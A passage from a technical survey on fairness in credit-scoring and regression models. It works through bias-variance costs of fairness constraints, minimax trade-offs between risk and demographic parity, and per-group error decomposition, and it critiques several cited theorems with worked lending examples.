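Monotonicity gives the first inequality and the density ratio gives the second. In the table, high savings are twice as common among richer applicants as among poorer ones, so $C=2$ and the approval rate for richer applicants can be at most twice the rate for poorer applicants. A lender that approves exactly the applicants with high savings reaches this limit, with rates of 60% and 30%.

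That last rule does not use wealth. The bound covers every such rule, since equal scores satisfy $f(x,r)\le f(x,p)$, so it also limits the disparity that can result from leaving out a protected attribute. This limit is often loose. In the example of the two neighborhoods, $C$ is 9, while the groups' average scores differ by a factor of only 1.3. If some kinds of applicant exist only in the richer group, no finite $C$ exists and the bound gives no limit.

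Demographic parity does not guarantee that similar people are treated similarly. Suppose men and women had the same distribution of heights, and a sports team accepted every man above the median and every woman below it. The team would satisfy demographic parity, but it would accept only men among tall people and only women among short people.

In practice, monotonicity may still reduce disparity. Wang and Gupta trained models to rank 619,327 classroom projects that teachers posted for donors, and required that a project's score never fall as the school's poverty level or the number of students reached rises. The largest shortfall of a poorer group relative to a richer one fell from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points in a model with just those two features, and from 0.75 to 0.26 points in a model with 28. Additional features provide more ways to distinguish rich schools from poor ones, so the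 density ratios can be larger and the constraint's guarantee weaker.

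## The effect on bias, variance and overall error

A fairness constraint improves overall accuracy only if it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias. Least squares gives exact formulas for both effects.

### One linear constraint in least squares

Suppose a lender predicts the profit on a loan from $d$ uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. The true relationship is $y=\beta^*\cdot x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the lender fits weights $\hat w$ to $n$ past borrowers. (Assume that the features are also uncorrelated with variance 1 in the sample, which makes the formulas exact.) The excess risk of a score with weights $w$ is then $\|w-\beta^*\|^2$, the sum of the squared errors in the weights. Ordinary least squares gets every weight right on average, with a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ each, so

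$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w-\beta^*\|^2=\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Now the lender has to give both groups the same average score. Let $u$ be the unit vector that points along the difference between the groups' average features. The disparity in average scores is proportional to $u\cdot w$, so the constraint is $u\cdot w=0$. With these features, fitting within the subspace and projecting afterward give the same weights, so the lender only has to subtract from $\hat w$ its component along $u$. Before the subtraction, that component had a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ and no bias. Afterward it has no variance but a squared bias of $(u\cdot\beta^*)^2$:

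$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat w_{\text{fair}}-\beta^*\|^2=\frac{(d-1)\,\sigma^2}{n}+(u\cdot\beta^*)^2.$$

The constraint lowers the error only if $(u\cdot\beta^*)^2<\sigma^2/n$.

With $\sigma^2=1$, $n=100$ and $d=10$, the unconstrained error is 0.100. If $u\cdot\beta^*=0.05$, the constrained error is $0.090+0.0025=0.0925$, a small improvement. If $u\cdot\beta^*=0.3$, it is $0.090+0.090=0.180$. These figures are averages over all applicants, so they don't show any difference in error between the groups, and they depend on the recorded profits being correct.

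The quantity $\sigma/\sqrt n$, here 0.1, is the standard error of the estimate $u\cdot\hat w$. The constraint therefore improves accuracy only when the true value of $u\cdot\beta^*$ is within one standard error of zero, and the lender cannot reliably detect an effect that small in its own sample. The condition becomes harder to meet as the sample grows. With $u\cdot\beta^*=0.05$, the constraint stops helping at 400 borrowers, and at 1,000 the error is 0.0100 without the constraint and 0.0115 with it.

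Even when the true coefficients satisfy the constraint, so that $u\cdot\beta^*=0$, imposing it removes only $1/d$ of the variance. In the example, that is 0.010 out of 0.100. With 1,000 features, it would be a thousandth of the variance.

When the features are correlated, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the squared bias becomes $(u\cdot\beta^*)^2/(u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u)$, but the variance still falls by $\sigma^2/n$. In the earlier example with weights (1, 1, 0.3), fitting within the fair subspace added 4.50 to the squared error. With a noise variance of 100, that constraint would improve accuracy only for a lender with 22 or fewer past borrowers.

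### The penalty that is best for accuracy

Suppose the lender adds $\lambda(u\cdot w)^2$ to the average squared error instead. This multiplies the component of $\hat w$ along $u$ by $s=1/(1+\lambda)$ and leaves the others alone. The error along $u$ is then

$$s^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-s)^2(u\cdot\beta^*)^2,$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=\sigma^2/\big(n(u\cdot\beta^*)^2\big)$. When $u\cdot\beta^*=0.3$, the best weight is 1/9 and $s=0.9$. The error along $u$ falls from 0.010 to 0.009, so the total falls to 0.099, but on average 90% of the disparity in mean scores remains.

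| $u\cdot\beta^*$ | Error, no constraint | Error, exact constraint | Error, best penalty | Disparity left by best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.0925 | 0.092 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.099 | 90% |

The best penalty has lower error than both alternatives in both rows, so a fairness penalty can improve accuracy while hardly making the model fairer. A lender that tunes the penalty weight for accuracy on held-out borrowers is aiming for this best penalty, which removes less disparity as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers and $u\cdot\beta^*=0.3$, it leaves 99.9% of the disparity. To remove 90% of the disparity with 100 borrowers, the lender needs a weight of 9, which raises its error to 0.163.

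Centorrino and colleagues also show that the squared distance between a penalized model and the constrained one shrinks like $1/\rho^2$ as the penalty weight $\rho$ grows. Doubling a large weight therefore divides the squared distance by about four.

A tolerance can also be looser than it sounds. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) limits the share of a score's explained variance that comes from the sensitive attribute. A limit of zero forces the attribute's weights to zero, and a limit near 100% gives almost the ordinary least-squares fit. Suppose the feature along $u$ is group membership itself, with a weight of 0.3, and the other features explain a variance of 0.81. Group membership then explains 0.09 of the total 0.90, so a limit of 10% would leave the entire disparity in place.

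### What partial parity costs

The squared bias in these formulas remains no matter how many borrowers the lender has. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, derive it for demographic parity when the lender can use any function of the applicant's features and group. They require the whole distribution of scores to match across groups, not just the average.

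The measure of unfairness, $\mathcal{U}(f)$, uses the Wasserstein distance. The squared distance between two groups' scores is the average squared difference between scores at the same rank. $\mathcal{U}(f)$ is the smallest possible weighted average of the squared distances from each group's score distribution to a single common distribution. If two groups are equally large and their score distributions are identical except that one is 30 percentage points higher, the best common distribution lies halfway between them, 15 points from each, so $\mathcal{U}=0.15^2=0.0225$.

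This measure is in the same units as squared error. Earlier work had shown that the best model with exact parity, $f_0$, has an excess risk of exactly $\mathcal{U}(f_B)$, the unfairness of the Bayes model. Chzhen and Schreuder extend the result to partial parity, in which the lender may keep a share $\alpha$ of the Bayes model's unfairness. The best such model is a weighted average of the two extremes,

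$$f_\alpha=\sqrt\alpha\,f_B+(1-\sqrt\alpha)\,f_0,\qquad R(f_\alpha)-R(f_B)=(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\;\mathcal{U}(f_B).$$

| Unfairness kept | Gap in scores kept | Added error, relative to exact parity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 9% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 32% | 47% |
| 1% | 10% | 81% |

Halving the unfairness adds less than a tenth as much error as removing it entirely. This is partly because unfairness is measured in squared units, so halving it still leaves 71% of the gap in scores. But even halving the gap itself adds only a quarter as much error as closing it.

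The added error has the same form as the bias term in least squares, with $s=\sqrt\alpha$. The parallel also holds for penalties, since a penalty of $\lambda\,\mathcal{U}(f)$ gives the model with $\sqrt\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)$. Because the curve of attainable risk and unfairness is convex, every level of partial parity has a penalty weight that produces it, unlike in the earlier example of three models.

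The weights in $\mathcal{U}$ determine how far each group's scores move. If the weights match the groups' shares of the population, the minority's scores move most, as in the projection formula of Nabi and colleagues. Weights inversely proportional to the groups' sizes mostly move the majority's scores, and equal weights move both groups' scores equally far. In every case the model keeps the order of applicants within each group.

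The curve has the same shape for every population, but its height, $\mathcal{U}(f_B)$, varies. The shape depends on squared loss, continuous scores and an unrestricted choice of function. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) traced similar curves for linear and logistic regression by varying a penalty weight. The curves had broadly similar shapes, and individual fairness generally increased error more than group fairness did, but the detailed trade-off varied by domain.

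Chzhen and Schreuder then add the cost of having only a sample. They use the minimax error, which is the lowest worst-case error that any algorithm can guarantee over a stated set of populations. Their main example is a linear model with $p$ normally distributed features and a separate intercept for each of $K$ groups, in which the features are independent of the group. Up to constant factors, the minimax error is the larger of two terms:

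$$\frac{\sigma^2(p+K)}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2\,\mathcal{U}(f_B).$$

More data reduces only the left-hand term. The least-squares example with $u\cdot\beta^*=0.3$ fits this model if there are eight features and two equally large groups, with intercepts 0.3 above and below their average. With 100 borrowers and exact parity, the terms are 0.10 and 0.09, so estimation and the fairness requirement contribute about equally to the error. With 1,000 borrowers they are 0.01 and 0.09, and nearly all of the error comes from the fairness requirement. The result ignores constant factors, so it doesn't capture the one-tenth reduction in estimation error that the exact formula gives.

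The lender can reach this rate by fitting ordinary least squares and then moving the groups' intercepts toward their average. It has to move them slightly further than $\alpha$ implies, because sampling error could otherwise leave the true unfairness above the limit.

### Why excess risk can be negative

Chzhen and Schreuder compare a trained model with the Bayes model. Under exact parity, the difference does not vanish with more data, so it is a poor test of how well an algorithm uses its sample. To test this, researchers compare the trained model with the best fair model instead. But *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) points out that in classification, the excess risk over the best fair model can be negative.

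Suppose two groups are equally large. Applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly between 20% and 100% in group $a$ and between 0% and 80% in group $b$. A lender makes the fewest mistakes if it approves everyone whose chance is above 50%. This rule approves 62.5% of group $a$ and 37.5% of group $b$, and misjudges 28.75% of applicants. The most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity uses a cutoff of 60% for group $a$ and 40% for group $b$. It approves half of each group and misjudges 30% of applicants. Relative to this fair rule, the unfair rule has an excess risk of −1.25 percentage points.

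Excess risk is guaranteed to be nonnegative only if the benchmark has the lowest risk of any model that training might return. The best fair model has the lowest risk only within the fair set. A lender that estimates the fair set from a sample can easily choose a model slightly outside it that makes fewer mistakes than the benchmark. If researchers ranked algorithms by excess risk, breaking the constraint could improve an algorithm's rank.

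Zeng and colleagues therefore add a charge for disparity. Let $\phi(f)$ be the approval rate in the favored group minus the rate in the other group, and let $\alpha$ again be the tolerance for this difference. When the constraint binds, the fairness-aware excess risk is

$$d_E(f)=R(f)-R(f_{\text{fair}})+t\,\big(\phi(f)-\alpha\big),$$

where $f_{\text{fair}}$ is the best fair classifier and $t$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. This is the difference between the two models' Lagrangians. In the example $t$ is 0.1, so the charge for 25 points of disparity is 2.5 points, and the unfair rule's fairness-aware excess risk is $-1.25+2.5=1.25$ points. Zeng and colleagues prove that $d_E$ is never negative. If the unconstrained optimum already meets the tolerance, $t$ is zero and $d_E$ is the ordinary excess risk.

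The penalty depends on the sign of the disparity. If a lender overcorrects and favors the other group, the penalty is subtracted from its total instead of added, although the total cannot fall below zero. A low $d_E$ is therefore no substitute for reporting the disparity itself.

Zeng and colleagues also propose a classifier with estimated cutoffs for each group. On the Adult income data, it gave these results:

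| Allowed disparity | Measured disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.8 points | 79.1% |
| 4 points | 3.3 points | 79.7% |
| 8 points | 7.4 points | 80.3% |
| 14 points | 13.5 points | 80.8% |

Reducing the disparity from 13.5 to 7.4 points lowered accuracy by half a point, and removing most of the rest lowered it by 1.2 points. Removing the last points of disparity added the most error per point, as in Chzhen and Schreuder's formula for regression.

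### Richer models and stricter criteria

Much of the least-squares analysis also applies to richer models. If the most accurate model violates the constraint, excluding it adds error that remains as the sample grows, while any reduction in variance shrinks. A penalty tuned only for accuracy will then leave more and more of the disparity in place, whatever the model.

The $1/d$ reduction in variance applies less generally. Regularization may already have removed part of the variance that a constraint would remove. If ridge regression has halved every weight in the example, the variance along $u$ has fallen to a quarter, so the constraint can remove only a quarter as much. In a neural network, the number of weights is a poor guide to the variance, so $1/d$ has no direct counterpart.

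Stricter criteria can even raise the variance. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2022), in *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*, let each group have its own weights and require the groups' score distributions to match. They measure the squared distance between a model's predictions and those of the best fair model. Suppose two groups are equally large and their weight vectors have lengths 1 and 0.25, so scores vary four times as much in the first group. To give both groups the same spread, the best fair model multiplies deviations from the group average by 0.625 in the first group and 2.5 in the second.

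The lender has to estimate the weights, and this step multiplies its estimation errors as well. The average of the squared factors is 3.3, compared with 1 when the weight vectors are equally long. With $M$ groups, the minimax error is of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2B^2\,dM}{n},$$

where $B^2$ is an upper limit on that average (and $B$ also limits the length of the weight vectors). Equalizing the spread of scores therefore has a statistical cost. Equalizing their averages may not, since the lower bound does not depend on how far the groups' average features differ, but the upper bound does, so the question is open.

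Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, generalizes this analysis beyond linear models. The lender first fits an ordinary regression for each group. It then learns an increasing function for each group that moves the scores to a common distribution. Let $\mathcal{E}_n$ be the minimax error of ordinary regression and $T_n$ the error from estimating these corrections. If the groups' samples are in proportion to their weights, the minimax error under parity satisfies

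$$\mathcal{E}_n\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_n^{\text{fair}}\;\le\;C\,\big(L^2\,\mathcal{E}_n+T_n\big),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $L$ limits how much a correction may stretch or compress differences between scores. The inequality on the left means that parity does not make the worst case easier than ordinary regression, provided the lender has no prior knowledge of how the groups differ.

With many features, $T_n$ hardly matters. In the standard theory, if the function being estimated has ten features and two derivatives, the squared error of ordinary regression shrinks like $n^{-2/7}$, so halving it takes about 11 times as much data. A correction with the same smoothness has only one input, the score, so its error shrinks like $n^{-4/5}$, and halving it takes 2.4 times as much data. The overall rate is therefore the same with parity as without it. A lender with images, text or hundreds of features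 should put most of its effort into the ordinary regression. However, $\mathcal{E}_n^{\text{fair}}$ measures the distance to the best fair model, so it leaves out the error that parity adds no matter how much data there is.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, turn the parity constraint into a hypothesis class that a lender can search without a constraint. Under their assumptions, the best fair model for many common losses has the form

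$$f(x,a)=Q\big(F_a(f_B(x,a))\big).$$

$F_a$ converts an applicant's score into a rank within group $a$, and $Q$ is a nondecreasing function that converts ranks into final scores. Every function of this form satisfies parity, because ranks have the same distribution in every group. The lender only has to choose $Q$, which it can do by fitting a nondecreasing curve to past outcomes. For squared loss, $Q$ averages the groups' scores at each rank. If the 80th-percentile score is 95% in one group and 75% in another of equal size, applicants at that percentile get 85% in both. The class still depends on the population through $F_a$ and $f_B$, which the lender has to estimate.

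For other losses, Feng and colleagues' method can be more accurate than first fitting an unconstrained model and then finding the closest fair one. They compared the two approaches on data from 1,994 American communities, with violent crime as the outcome and the predominant race as the protected attribute. Fitting $Q$ directly gave lower loss at low disparity. Their method also fits only one curve for all groups, whereas the two-step method fits one per group, which can be unstable when a group is small.

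Their guarantee is weaker than Fukuchi's. If $Q$ has two derivatives and the first step has a root-mean-square error of $r$, the bound on the final error is of order $r^{5/7}$ or $n^{-5/14}$, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 in the first step allows an error of about 0.04 in the final model. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller.

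A lender can reduce the permanent cost by requiring parity only where it matters, for example at the cutoff for approval. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* imposes parity at $m$ chosen cutoffs and restricts predictions to a grid of $k$ values. With $N$ applicants whose outcomes need not be known, the expected violation is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{k^2}{N},$$

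however poor the underlying regression is. With 10,000 applicants and ten grid values, both terms are 0.01. With 100 values, the second term is 1 and the bound is useless. A coarser grid makes parity easier to guarantee, but it adds an error of up to order $1/k$ because predictions have to be rounded. The bound on accuracy uses the excess of the penalized risk, which avoids negative values in the same way as Zeng and colleagues' measure. It includes the error of the underlying regression and a fairness term that grows in proportion to $m$.

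In classification, the lender has to estimate the groups' cutoffs. Zeng and colleagues prove that when the constraint binds and approval rates change continuously with the cutoffs, no algorithm can guarantee a fairness-aware excess risk below the order of

$$n^{-(\gamma+1)b/(2b+d)}+n^{-(\gamma+1)/(2\gamma)}.$$

The first term is the usual error from learning repayment probabilities from $d$ features, where $b$ measures how smooth those probabilities are. The second is the error from estimating the cutoffs. A larger $\gamma$ means fewer applicants are close to a cutoff. This makes ordinary classification easier, but it can make the right cutoff harder to find, because moving the cutoff barely changes the approval rate. The second term dominates only if $\gamma>1+d/(2b)$. For example, with ten features and $b=2$, $\gamma$ has to exceed 3.5. At $\gamma=4$, the constraint slows the convergence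 rate from $n^{-0.71}$ to $n^{-0.63}$.

*Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar result when the input is a whole curve, such as an account balance over a year. Its classifier summarizes each curve by its first $J$ components. For equal opportunity, the paper bounds the fairness-aware excess risk by the sum of a variance, a squared bias from dropping the remaining components, and a term due to the fairness constraint. Keeping more components raises the variance and lowers the bias. In the most favorable case, the variance is of order $J/n$, while the fairness term is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The fairness term is therefore about as large as the error from estimating one more parameter, whereas an exact linear constraint in least squares removes the error from estimating one parameter.

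Hu and colleagues also bound the difference in ordinary risk between the trained classifier and the best fair one. To do so, they add a term equal to the multiplier times the amount by which the disparity misses its target, an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 borrowers and a multiplier of 0.1, as in the example of the two cutoffs, a miss of one percentage point changes the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. The error rate falls if the trained classifier is less fair than the lender intended.

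## How a small hypothesis class can widen gaps between groups

The formulas for bias and variance average the error over all applicants. A model from a small hypothesis class can have a low average error and still fit one group far worse than another. Restricting the class therefore doesn't by itself make a model fairer, and some restrictions create a disparity that ordinary training over a larger class would have avoided.

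### One slope for two groups

Suppose a lender predicts the profit on a loan, $y$, from a single feature $x$ that has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. For 80% of applicants $y=x$, and for the other 20% $y=-x$. (The feature might be how often people change jobs, if this reflects promotions in one group and layoffs in the other.) With one slope $w$ for everyone, the squared error is $(1-w)^2$ in the majority and $(1+w)^2$ in the minority. The average error is

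$$0.8(1-w)^2+0.2(1+w)^2=0.64+(w-0.6)^2.$$

| Model | Slopes | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shared slope | 0.6 for both | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Half the gap | 0.3 for both | 0.49 | 1.69 | 0.73 |
| Equal errors | 0 for both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group-specific slopes | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both groups must share one slope, ordinary training picks 0.6. The minority's error is then 16 times the majority's, and the minority would be better off if the lender ignored the feature and predicted zero for everyone. A slope of zero is the only one in this class that gives the groups equal errors, but it makes the predictions useless.

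The class with group-specific slopes contains every shared slope, and ordinary training over it removes both the error and the disparity. So the disparity comes from restricting the class to shared slopes. A more flexible function of $x$ would not help, because the lender already uses the best prediction from $x$ alone, which is $0.8x-0.2x=0.6x$. The limitation is that functions in the class cannot use group membership. A demographic parity constraint would not help either. If $x$ has the same distribution in both groups, so do the scores for any shared slope, and the lender satisfies parity even with the 16-fold difference in errors.

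With a small, noisy sample, separate slopes also have a cost, because the lender estimates each from fewer borrowers. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$, let the groups' true slopes differ by $\Delta$, and let one group make up a share $p$ of the $n$ borrowers. (Assume again that $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in each group's sample.) A separate slope for that group has variance $\sigma^2/(pn)$. The shared slope has variance $\sigma^2/n$ but a squared bias of $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$. Separate slopes therefore lower the group's error if

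$$\Delta^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,n}.$$

Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ doesn't change the condition, so either both groups gain from separate slopes or both lose. With 100 borrowers, $\sigma^2=1$ and an 80–20 split, both groups gain if the slopes differ by more than 0.25. With $d$ uncorrelated features, the right-hand side of the condition is $d$ times as large, and separate models can hurt both groups if the groups are similar.

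### Noise, bias and variance in each group

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, apply the bias-variance decomposition to each group separately. The expected difference in error between groups $a$ and $b$ is

$$\big|(N_a-N_b)+(B_a-B_b)+(V_a-V_b)\big|.$$

$N$ is the noise, the error of the best prediction from the available features. $B$ is the bias (squared, for squared loss), and $V$ is the variance. For yes-or-no predictions, the majority vote of models trained on different samples replaces the average prediction, and the formula needs extra weights. For example, variance reduces the error where the majority vote differs from the best prediction, because a model that disagrees with the vote agrees with the best prediction.

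Each term has a different remedy. If the bias differs, as in the two-slope example, the class is too rigid to fit both groups, and the lender should try a more flexible one. If the variance differs, the lender should collect more data, especially from the group with fewer borrowers. If the noise differs, neither helps, and the lender needs new information about applicants. Chen and colleagues prove that when the noise differs, no model has equal expected errors for both groups unless it adds bias or variance or uses new information. For example, if the best prediction is wrong for 10% of one group and 20% of the other, a lender with no new information can equalize the error rates only by making the first group's predictions worse.

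The differences in noise and bias between two groups can have opposite signs and offset each other. Suppose one group has noise of 0.2 and no bias, and the other has noise of 0.1 and bias of 0.1, so both have an error of 0.2. A richer class that removes the bias lowers the second group's error to 0.1. This opens a gap of 0.1, although neither group's predictions have got worse. The size of a gap is therefore a poor guide to whether the class is adequate.

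The terms are also hard to estimate. A lender can measure variance by retraining on resampled data, but it cannot easily separate bias from noise. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing two models, on the grounds that their noise cancels. That is correct for squared loss. For yes-or-no predictions, the weight on the noise depends on how often the model agrees with the best prediction, so the cancellation is not exact. They also fit a learning curve to each group's error,

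$$\text{error}_g(n)=\alpha_g\,n^{-\beta_g}+\delta_g,$$

where $\delta_g$ is the part that more data of the same kind would not remove.

### Income, mortality and book reviews

Chen and colleagues trained random forests on the Adult data to predict high incomes, with gender left out. The error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men, with a 95% margin of error of 6.9 points. But the model missed 44.8% of the women with high incomes and 38.8% of the men, so which gender fared worse depends on the measure. The gap in missed high earners shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and would be about 4 points with unlimited data, according to the fitted curves. With only 1,000 people, a fairness constraint would have reduced accuracy to remove a gap that more data would have partly closed.

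Noise seems to explain much of the difference in overall error. A nearest-neighbor method estimated the lowest achievable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Base rates contribute to this difference, since about 30% of the men and 10% of the women had high incomes. Predicting a low income for everyone would therefore be wrong three times as often for men. Chen and colleagues also looked for subgroups with large gaps and found that, among managers and executives, the model wrongly predicted low incomes for 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. They suggest recording managerial jobs in finer categories.

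They had also tried separate models for men and women, and errors rose for both groups. This fits the condition for separate slopes, since the data had 105 features.

The second study predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the sample and White patients made up 71%, so group size alone cannot explain the differences. Error rates across ethnic groups ranged from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among cardiac patients. More notes seemed unlikely to reduce error for the cancer patients, so Chen and colleagues recommend adding features such as laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

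The third study predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. When Chen and colleagues fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. More data on the smaller group can close this gap and even reverse it. Their evidence that the two groups have equal noise is weaker. They cite learning curves that level off at errors of about 0.001 for both groups, but errors that small would mean predicting star ratings almost perfectly from text.

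All three analyses assume that past discrimination has not distorted the recorded outcomes.

### Training that favors simple functions

A large hypothesis class does not protect a minority if the training algorithm prefers simple functions within it, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that real learners do prefer them. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) trained neural networks on balanced data with identical label distributions in each group. Some groups were still harder for the networks to learn than others, and the networks amplified the difference. Because this effect depends on the model as well as the data, Bell and Sagun recommend auditing each model, not only its dataset.

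With unbalanced data, the gap between groups also depends on the length of training. In *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025), the minority's accuracy lagged behind the majority's early in training and caught up later, on both training and test data. Networks with more capacity needed less extra training to catch up, but still needed some. A lender that stops training early to limit variance may stop before the minority has caught up.

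*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) reports a result in the opposite direction, but it measures unfairness by how well a second model can detect someone's group from each feature's contribution to the prediction. On income data from California, decision trees with one or two levels were less unfair by this measure than deeper ones, and unfairness rose with complexity until it leveled off. A tree with one split gives the second model little information, and a constant prediction gives it none. Simple models can treat groups alike in this sense and still make far more mistakes about one of them.

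### Simplification and the disadvantaged group

Many lenders choose simple models so that people can understand and check them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that this sacrifices both accuracy and equity. In their framework, a lender ranks applicants and approves the top share. Efficiency is the average value of the approved applicants, such as their repayment rate. Equity is the disadvantaged group's share of them. They make four assumptions:

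- An applicant's value $f(x)$ depends on the features $x$ and not on the group.
- The advantaged group $a$ is better represented, relative to the disadvantaged group $b$, at every step up in value. If $\mu$ is the share of the population with given features and group, then $f(x)>f(x')$ implies $\mu(x,a)/\mu(x,b)>\mu(x',a)/\mu(x',b)$.
- No two different sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence, apart from members of the two groups with identical features.
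- A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a short decision tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's true average. At least one cell mixes applicants of different value.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is at least as efficient and as equitable at every approval rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. To construct it, they take a few people out of their cell, either members of group $b$ with above-average value or members of group $a$ with below-average value, and rank them separately. They also prove that simplification creates a reason to discriminate, because adding group membership to a simplified rule that ignores it makes the rule more efficient and less equitable.

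Suppose the groups are equally large, and 60% of group $a$ and 30% of group $b$ have high savings. Applicants with high savings repay at a rate of 90%, and those with low savings repay at a rate of 50%. The lender approves 45% of applicants and breaks ties at random.

| Rule | Repayment rate of those approved | Group b's share of those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore savings and group | 68% | 50% |
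| Ignore savings, use group | 74% | 0% |
| Approve group b's savers first, then others at random | 73% | 61% |
| Use savings, ignore group | 90% | 33% |

A lender that knows everyone's savings gains nothing from knowing their group. If it ignores savings, group membership becomes a proxy for them, and the lender can raise the repayment rate by approving only members of group $a$. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading admission essays. Disadvantaged students can no longer stand out by writing excellent essays, and the college now has a reason to count disadvantage against applicants. They also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records.

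The third rule in the table raises both measures, which is the kind of improvement the theorem guarantees. However, it ranks a saver in group $b$ above an identical saver in group $a$, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that institutions often use markers of disadvantage, such as geography, and that one can assess a ban only by working out its effects. The fourth rule is what a lender would get by training a richer model that ignores the group. It is much more efficient than the simple rule but less equitable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note the same pattern in an example of their own. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a lender who replaces a short decision tree with a large model will approve more of the disadvantaged group.

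A limit on the number of features can make group membership the best feature to use, even when it adds no information about creditworthiness once an applicant's qualifications are known. Suppose applicants are creditworthy if they have at least two of three qualifications. Members of group $a$ have each one with probability 90%, and members of group $b$ with probability 10%. A lender wants to approve half of all applicants and can check only one fact about each. If it approves everyone with a particular qualification, 91% of those approved will be creditworthy. If it approves everyone in group $a$ instead, 97% will be.

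The assumption about disadvantage is essential. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which the average value is 0.182 in group $a$ and 0.174 in group $b$, but group $b$ has the higher average both among people with a certain feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among those without it (0.05 against 0.047). This is Simpson's paradox again. If the lender simplifies the rule to use only that feature, adding group membership now helps group $b$ and also raises efficiency.

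Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models and other restricted function classes. Their proof doesn't apply to linear models, because a linear score does not equal the true average outcome of the people who receive it. The two-slope example also breaks the first assumption, because the outcome at a given $x$ depends on the group, so its disparity has a different cause. The survey *SoK* (2023) groups Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results with other evidence that simplicity reduces accuracy or fairness. It adds that fairness methods can also reduce simplicity, because they often transform the features in ways that people cannot interpret.

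### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

In *No-Free-Fairness*, Than (2026) attributes disparity to the task, the model class and the finite sample, and gives a theorem for each. Let $R_B$ be the error in a subgroup that makes up a share $p$ of the population, $R_{\text{rest}}$ the error among everyone else, and $\rho=R_{\text{rest}}/R_B$. Parity means $\rho=1$, and a smaller $\rho$ means the subgroup fares worse.

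The theorem about tasks assumes that even the most accurate rule has a positive error $R_B^*$ in the subgroup. Every rule then satisfies

$$R(f)\ \ge\ \begin{cases}\rho\,R_B^* & \text{if } \rho\le 1,\\ \rho\,(1-p)\,R_B^* & \text{if } \rho>1.\end{cases}$$

This follows because the overall error is a weighted average of $R_B$ and $\rho R_B$, and no rule can bring $R_B$ below $R_B^*$. If the best rule for the subgroup misclassifies 20% of its members, a lender with equal error rates misclassifies at least 20% of everyone.

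Than's conclusion that any rule is "either bad or unfair" is too strong. If the best rule misclassifies 20% of each group, it achieves parity without giving up any accuracy. A trade-off arises only when the groups differ in noise, as Chen and colleagues had already shown. Than also presents demographic parity as a special case in which each approval counts as a loss. But the rule that minimizes this loss rejects everyone and has zero loss in every group, so the theorem's assumption fails.

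The theorem about model classes has the same formula, but $R_B^*$ is the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve on the subgroup. It applies only when no model in the class fits the subgroup perfectly. In the two-slope example, a slope of −1 fits the minority perfectly, so the theorem does not apply, even though the shared slope produces a large disparity. The theorem would apply if the lender also required that scores never fall as $x$ rises. The minority's lowest error would then be 1, at a slope of zero, and parity would require an average error of at least 1. The theorem therefore does not cover classes that can fit each group perfectly on its own but not both with one function.

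For finite samples, Than considers yes-or-no tasks without noise, in which some rule is right about everyone. The theorem states that for every learning algorithm there is such a task with

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R_{\text{rest}}}{\max(R_B,\,c)}\right]\ge\frac14,$$

where $c$ is a floor between 0 and 1 that prevents division by very small errors. Than takes this as proof that learning from a sample creates disparity even with perfect data. But parity corresponds to a ratio of 1, so a lower bound of 1/4 does not rule it out. An algorithm that tosses a coin for each applicant is wrong about half of each group. With any floor up to 0.5, its ratio is 1, so it satisfies the bound with no disparity at all.

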